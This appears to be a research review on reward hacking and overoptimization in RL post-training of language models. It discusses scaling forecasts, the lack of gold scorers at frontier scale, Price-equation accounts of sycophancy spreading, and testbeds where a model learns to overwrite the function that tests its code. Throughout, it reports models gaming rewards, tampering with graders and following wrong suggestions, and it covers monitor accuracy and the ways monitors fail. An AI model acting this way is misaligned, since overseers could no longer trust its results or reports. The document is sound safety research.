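pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

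Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. With a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

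The team also found that a method that does better in a short run can do worse in a long one. Suppose two training recipes both start at 20% and have B = 2. One has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway there in 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 61% but takes 3,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first recipe leads by 35% to 24%. They are even at about 4,600 GPU-hours, and by 10,000 the second leads by 58% to 50%. Anyone who compared them only early on would choose the wrong recipe, but fitting a curve to each would reveal the crossing. The same could happen with an ensemble or a KL penalty that looks best in a short experiment, so studies of remedies should report results at several training lengths.

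These forecasts are much less useful for overoptimization. They predict the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, which is a proxy reward, and the formula can only rise towards its ceiling, so it can't describe a gold reward that peaks and then falls. In runs with small batches, Khatri and colleagues saw the held-out pass rate keep improving after scores on other benchmarks had stalled. The cause may have been poor generalization rather than reward hacking, but the fitted curve would not have predicted either.

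A peak is also harder to predict than a ceiling. Across three repeated runs, the margin of error was 0.02, or 3%, on a ceiling of about 0.61. But in the 2022 law for reward models, a modest error in the coefficient b can move the predicted peak several-fold.

The successful forecasts also extend a run only two- or threefold, whereas Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3. When Cheng and colleagues tested similar curves, the accuracy of the predictions varied with the mix of training tasks and the kind of task predicted.

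*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen, 2026) instead extrapolates the model's weights, estimating their final change from a short early stretch of training. The paper reports keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance, with tests on 13 language models. A laboratory could use this method to preview a finished policy using little compute and look for hacks in it. But the preview could keep the reasoning performance and still miss the hacks. In Beigi's largest run, sustained hacking began so late that a forecast from the first 50 steps might well have missed it.

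### The gold-model problem

Most controlled experiments on overoptimization rely on a gold scorer that is better at judging answers than the policy is at fooling it. Researchers can arrange this by keeping the policy small. There may be no such scorer for a frontier policy, so the method that revealed overoptimization in small models may not work at frontier scale, where the problem matters most.

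A gold score can be noisy, as long as the policy can't raise it by learning the same tricks that raise the proxy. If raters' mistakes are random and their ratings have a standard deviation of one point, 500 ratings from each of two checkpoints would measure the difference between the checkpoints' average scores to within about 0.12 points.

Experimenters could get around this problem by weakening the training signal instead of looking for a stronger judge. They could use a small model as the rater, as suggested for retraining, and vary how far its accuracy falls below the gold scorer's. If the peak in gold reward shifts smoothly earlier as this gap widens, developers would have a rough idea of how large a gap is safe.

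Using people as the weakened raters would put real human errors into the training signal while keeping a trustworthy gold score. For example, non-specialists could have ten minutes to choose between two chemistry answers, and chemists could later check the same answers without a time limit.

Slow expert review is the most direct substitute at the frontier, but it takes a lot of expert time. If checking a long piece of work takes five hours, 100 reviews from each of two checkpoints take 1,000 hours. With the same standard deviation of one point, these reviews would detect a real fall of 0.4 points about four times in five, and would usually miss a fall of 0.1. Experts can also miss errors that the policy has learned to hide. A laboratory could measure how often they do by planting known errors in some answers, although errors that a policy has found through long optimization are probably harder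 to spot.

A laboratory can evaluate some work without a judge by waiting to see whether a forecast comes true, or whether a program runs for six months or has to be replaced. These outcomes arrive too late to guide the run that produced the policy, but the laboratory could give the same tasks to several saved checkpoints and compare the results later. Forecasts suit this best because a forecaster usually can't influence the event. User satisfaction is a riskier measure, since flattery might keep people coming back for months.

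Machine-checked proofs come closest to a gold score that works at any level of capability. In a language such as Lean, a small program checks every step and rejects invalid ones, however convincing they look. A laboratory could therefore train its strongest model to write formal proofs, with rewards from a language-model judge that reads the proofs without running the checker. The experimenters would run the checker only on saved outputs. If the judge's scores rise while the share of valid proofs falls, the trained model is overoptimizing.

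The checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so the experimenter must set the statements in advance or the policy could prove something easier. The experiment could show that a capable policy overoptimizes against a fallible judge, but it wouldn't show how long training stays safe on other kinds of work, because a judge's mistakes about proofs may differ from its mistakes about legal advice or fiction.

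### Theories that small models can test

If no gold scorer exists at the frontier, a theory that has passed tests on small models becomes more valuable, because researchers can use it to decide what to measure in a large run. Several new theories describe training as a form of natural selection, in which responses with higher rewards become more common, and so do any traits they share.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A *trait* is anything measurable about a response, such as whether it agrees with the user, and s is the response's score on that trait. For each response, ω is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

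change in average trait = covariance of ω and s + average of ω × (change in s)

The last term is zero for any trait on which a given response always gets the same score, such as agreement with the user. Suppose 20% of responses agree with the user's guess, and a training step makes those responses 10% more probable. The other responses must then become 2.5% less probable. The covariance is 0.02, so agreement rises from 20% to 22%, even if the reward doesn't measure agreement.

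To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained versions of a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right, then tested the models on prompts with wrong suggestions.

| Correct suggestions in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
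|---|---|
| None given | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The models trained without suggestions learned the arithmetic and got 99% of the test questions right, so following suggestions wasn't the only way to earn a high reward. The reward was also always accurate, so a perfect verifier wouldn't have stopped the models from learning to follow suggestions. Runs with identical settings had different outcomes, which shows that a single run can be misleading.

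In every condition, Soubki and colleagues used the Price equation to calculate a change in the habit that was within 0.016 of the change they measured. The equation is true by definition and ω is known only after each step, so this agreement shows only that researchers can estimate the terms accurately from samples. The team calls the equation an accounting tool and says that forecasting would need a further assumption about how the covariance changes during training.

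A second experiment, which tracked 15 features of a 2-billion-parameter model's internal activity over 20 training steps, shows why. Features that initially correlated with high rewards generally became stronger, and those that correlated with low rewards became weaker. Most of the change was over by steps 3 to 5, but the model's accuracy kept improving. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction of change but not how far it would go.

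Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a related framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. For example, if a policy gets 1,000 updates on one task, all of them can reinforce a trick for that task. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 tasks, only ten can reinforce each task's own trick, while all 1,000 can reinforce a habit of working out what graders reward.

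The toy model in *Physics of RL* makes this prediction more exact. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to take over. The boundary is nearly a straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold fall in the starting rate would multiply the variety needed by about the same factor.

A university group could test this with nine runs. It would fine-tune a small model to reason about its grader in 0.1%, 1% or 10% of responses, then train each version for the same number of steps on 1, 10 or 100 kinds of task. Every task would need its own exploitable flaw, so that the model could learn specific tricks instead of the general habit. If repeating the runs at three model sizes gave a straight boundary with the same slope each time, laboratories would have a reason to measure how often a model already reasons about its grader before they train it on varied tasks. If variety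 had no effect at any size, that would be evidence against the theory.

Other theories make conflicting predictions about hacks that earn the same reward as correct answers. In the reweighting calculation for pass/fail rewards, the ratio of hacks to correct answers never changes. In a toy model by the research group Geodesic, whichever starts out more common keeps growing relative to the other. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the KL penalty. Without it, the policy in their model settles on whatever was most common at the start. If 10% of a policy's responses are initially correct and 1% are hacks, hacks end up as 9% of passing answers with even a tiny penalty and almost none without one. Real runs stop before reaching either limit, so a small experiment with and without a penalty would show which limit better predicts their results.

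Geodesic's model also shows why stopping an experiment too soon can mislead. In the model, an honest attempt succeeds 80% of the time and a hack always succeeds. A policy that rarely hacks at the start learns the honest solution first, then switches to the hack with enough further training. Someone who saw only a short run might conclude that a good starting point had solved the problem. The group warns that its toy models aren't proof that language models behave this way, but anyone testing a safer starting policy should keep training well after performance levels off.

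### Open testbeds with known hacks

A *testbed* with a planted flaw avoids the gold-model problem, because the experimenter knows exactly what counts as a hack. In an open testbed from December 2025, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solves programming problems and can overwrite the function that tests its answers. Before this training, the model hacks or tries to hack in 0.09% of its responses. After 200 training steps, which take about three hours on four high-end GPUs, it hacks in about 79%.

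This testbed was used to compare training interventions, with three runs of each. Penalizing hacks flagged by a perfect monitor kept hacking near zero. When the monitor was right 90% of the time and erred at random, one of the three runs still learned to hack. None of the three runs learned to hack when the penalty came from a monitor that read the model's internal activity, although that monitor was right only about 80% of the time. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how useful a monitor is, just as an error count is for a verifier.

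Researchers can also use testbeds to check a remedy at several model sizes. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that a policy penalized by a monitor will learn hacks that the monitor misses. Its method, GRAFT, leaves flagged responses unpenalized but lets the policy learn from them only through an extra set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. This can remove hacks that the monitor never flagged, presumably because the policy learned them in the same parameters.

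*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) covers models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, about a 60-fold range. It also describes a similar effect in a 32-billion-parameter model. That model learned from transcripts written by frontier models rather than through its own reinforcement learning, so it is weaker evidence about what a larger policy would discover during training.

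Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models and simple monitors. The method probably works only if the hacks a monitor misses resemble the ones it catches. A planted flaw makes this likely, because there are few ways to exploit it. A frontier policy might find many unrelated hacks, and testing a larger model in the same testbed wouldn't reproduce that variety. A better next step would be a testbed with dozens of different flaws, some invisible to the monitor.

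### Sorting the questions

The main questions break into narrower ones, some of which need much less access than others. In this table, "small" means a university group could settle the question. "Trend" means small models can show the direction of an effect but not its size at the frontier.

| Question | Where researchers can answer it | Reason | Cheapest informative experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
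| Does the gold reward fall during current production runs? | Frontier | The answer depends on the laboratory's own policy, tasks and graders | Blind expert ratings of saved checkpoints |
| Do resets and old labels make retraining safer? | Small | Experimenters can vary both directly | Change one at a time in a single setup |
| Does retraining work when raters know less than the policy? | Trend | Small models can reproduce the gap in accuracy, but not experts' mistakes | Labels from weak raters, with a strong scorer for evaluation only |
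| Do different reward models make the same mistakes after heavy optimization? | Trend | A more capable policy may find more of the shared mistakes | Score one optimized policy's outputs with several open reward models, at three policy sizes |
| Does a KL penalty beat early stopping? | Small | Researchers understand the penalty and can match runs by distance | Compare best checkpoints across several penalties and run lengths |
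| Do rubrics reward answers that experts like less? | Small | The fault is in the rubric, so a modest policy can reveal it | Physicians compare answers from before and after training, without the rubric |
| Do hacks that work on many tasks spread faster? | Small | Experimenters can set how many tasks share a hack | Classify the wrong programs that Zhang released |
| Does more reinforcement learning increase siding with the grader, at equal ability? | Trend | Small models may lack the ability to model a grader | Train a small model for longer and a large one briefly, then compare |
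| Does varied training favour reward-seeking? | Trend | The theory is testable, but the starting rate at the frontier is unknown | Nine runs that vary starting rate and number of tasks |
| Does a frontier policy tamper with graders during long tasks? | Frontier | It takes both ability and access to realistic systems | Audit accepted outputs from a production run |

A trend in small experiments is most useful when it shows overoptimization getting worse, because success with a small policy doesn't rule out errors in the reward that only a more capable policy would exploit.

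Three of the frontier-scale experiments that would be most informative for laboratories need only material from a finished training run: rating checkpoints, testing whether the checkpoints side with the grader, and auditing accepted outputs. Outside researchers could do much of this work without the weights if a laboratory gave them samples and scores.

### What frontier access is worth

Because so few people have frontier access, it makes sense to estimate how much a question would gain from it. A simple estimate is

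value = chance the answer changes practice × benefit if it does × (1 − chance a small study would give the answer)

Consider whether retraining works when raters know less than the policy. Suppose the answer has a 30% chance of changing what developers do, the benefit would be 10 on an arbitrary scale, and a small study has a 20% chance of settling the question. The value of a frontier-scale study is then 0.3 × 10 × 0.8 = 2.4, where 0.8 is the chance that a small study doesn't settle it. If the same figures for whether to keep old labels are 60%, 2 and 80%, the value is 0.6 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.24, a tenth as much, even though developers are twice as likely to act on the answer.

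These inputs are guesses, so it's worth checking how much the result depends on them.

| Assumption | Less capable raters | Old labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original guesses | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| Developers are only 10% likely to act on the answer about raters | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| The benefit of the answer about raters is 4, not 10 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| A small study has an 80% chance of settling either question | 0.6 | 0.24 |
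| The benefit is 4 and a small study has an 80% chance | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Small studies of both questions have already failed | 3.0 | 1.2 |

No single change reverses the order, but two changes together produce a tie. The last row shows why small studies should usually come first. A cheap study of old labels may settle the question and save the laboratory the expense of frontier access. If it doesn't, the value of frontier access for that question rises fivefold.

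The estimate leaves out cost. If the frontier study of raters cost 20 times as much as the one on old labels, it would provide half as much value per unit of cost (0.12 against 0.24). The estimate also assumes that a small study either settles a question or contributes nothing, so it undervalues small studies that only show a trend.

For a university group, the last factor should be the chance that a small study *would* give the answer. With the original guesses, a small study of less capable raters is worth 0.3 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.6, and one of old labels is worth 0.6 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.96. This reverses the order, so a university and a laboratory could agree on all the estimates and still be right to work on different questions.
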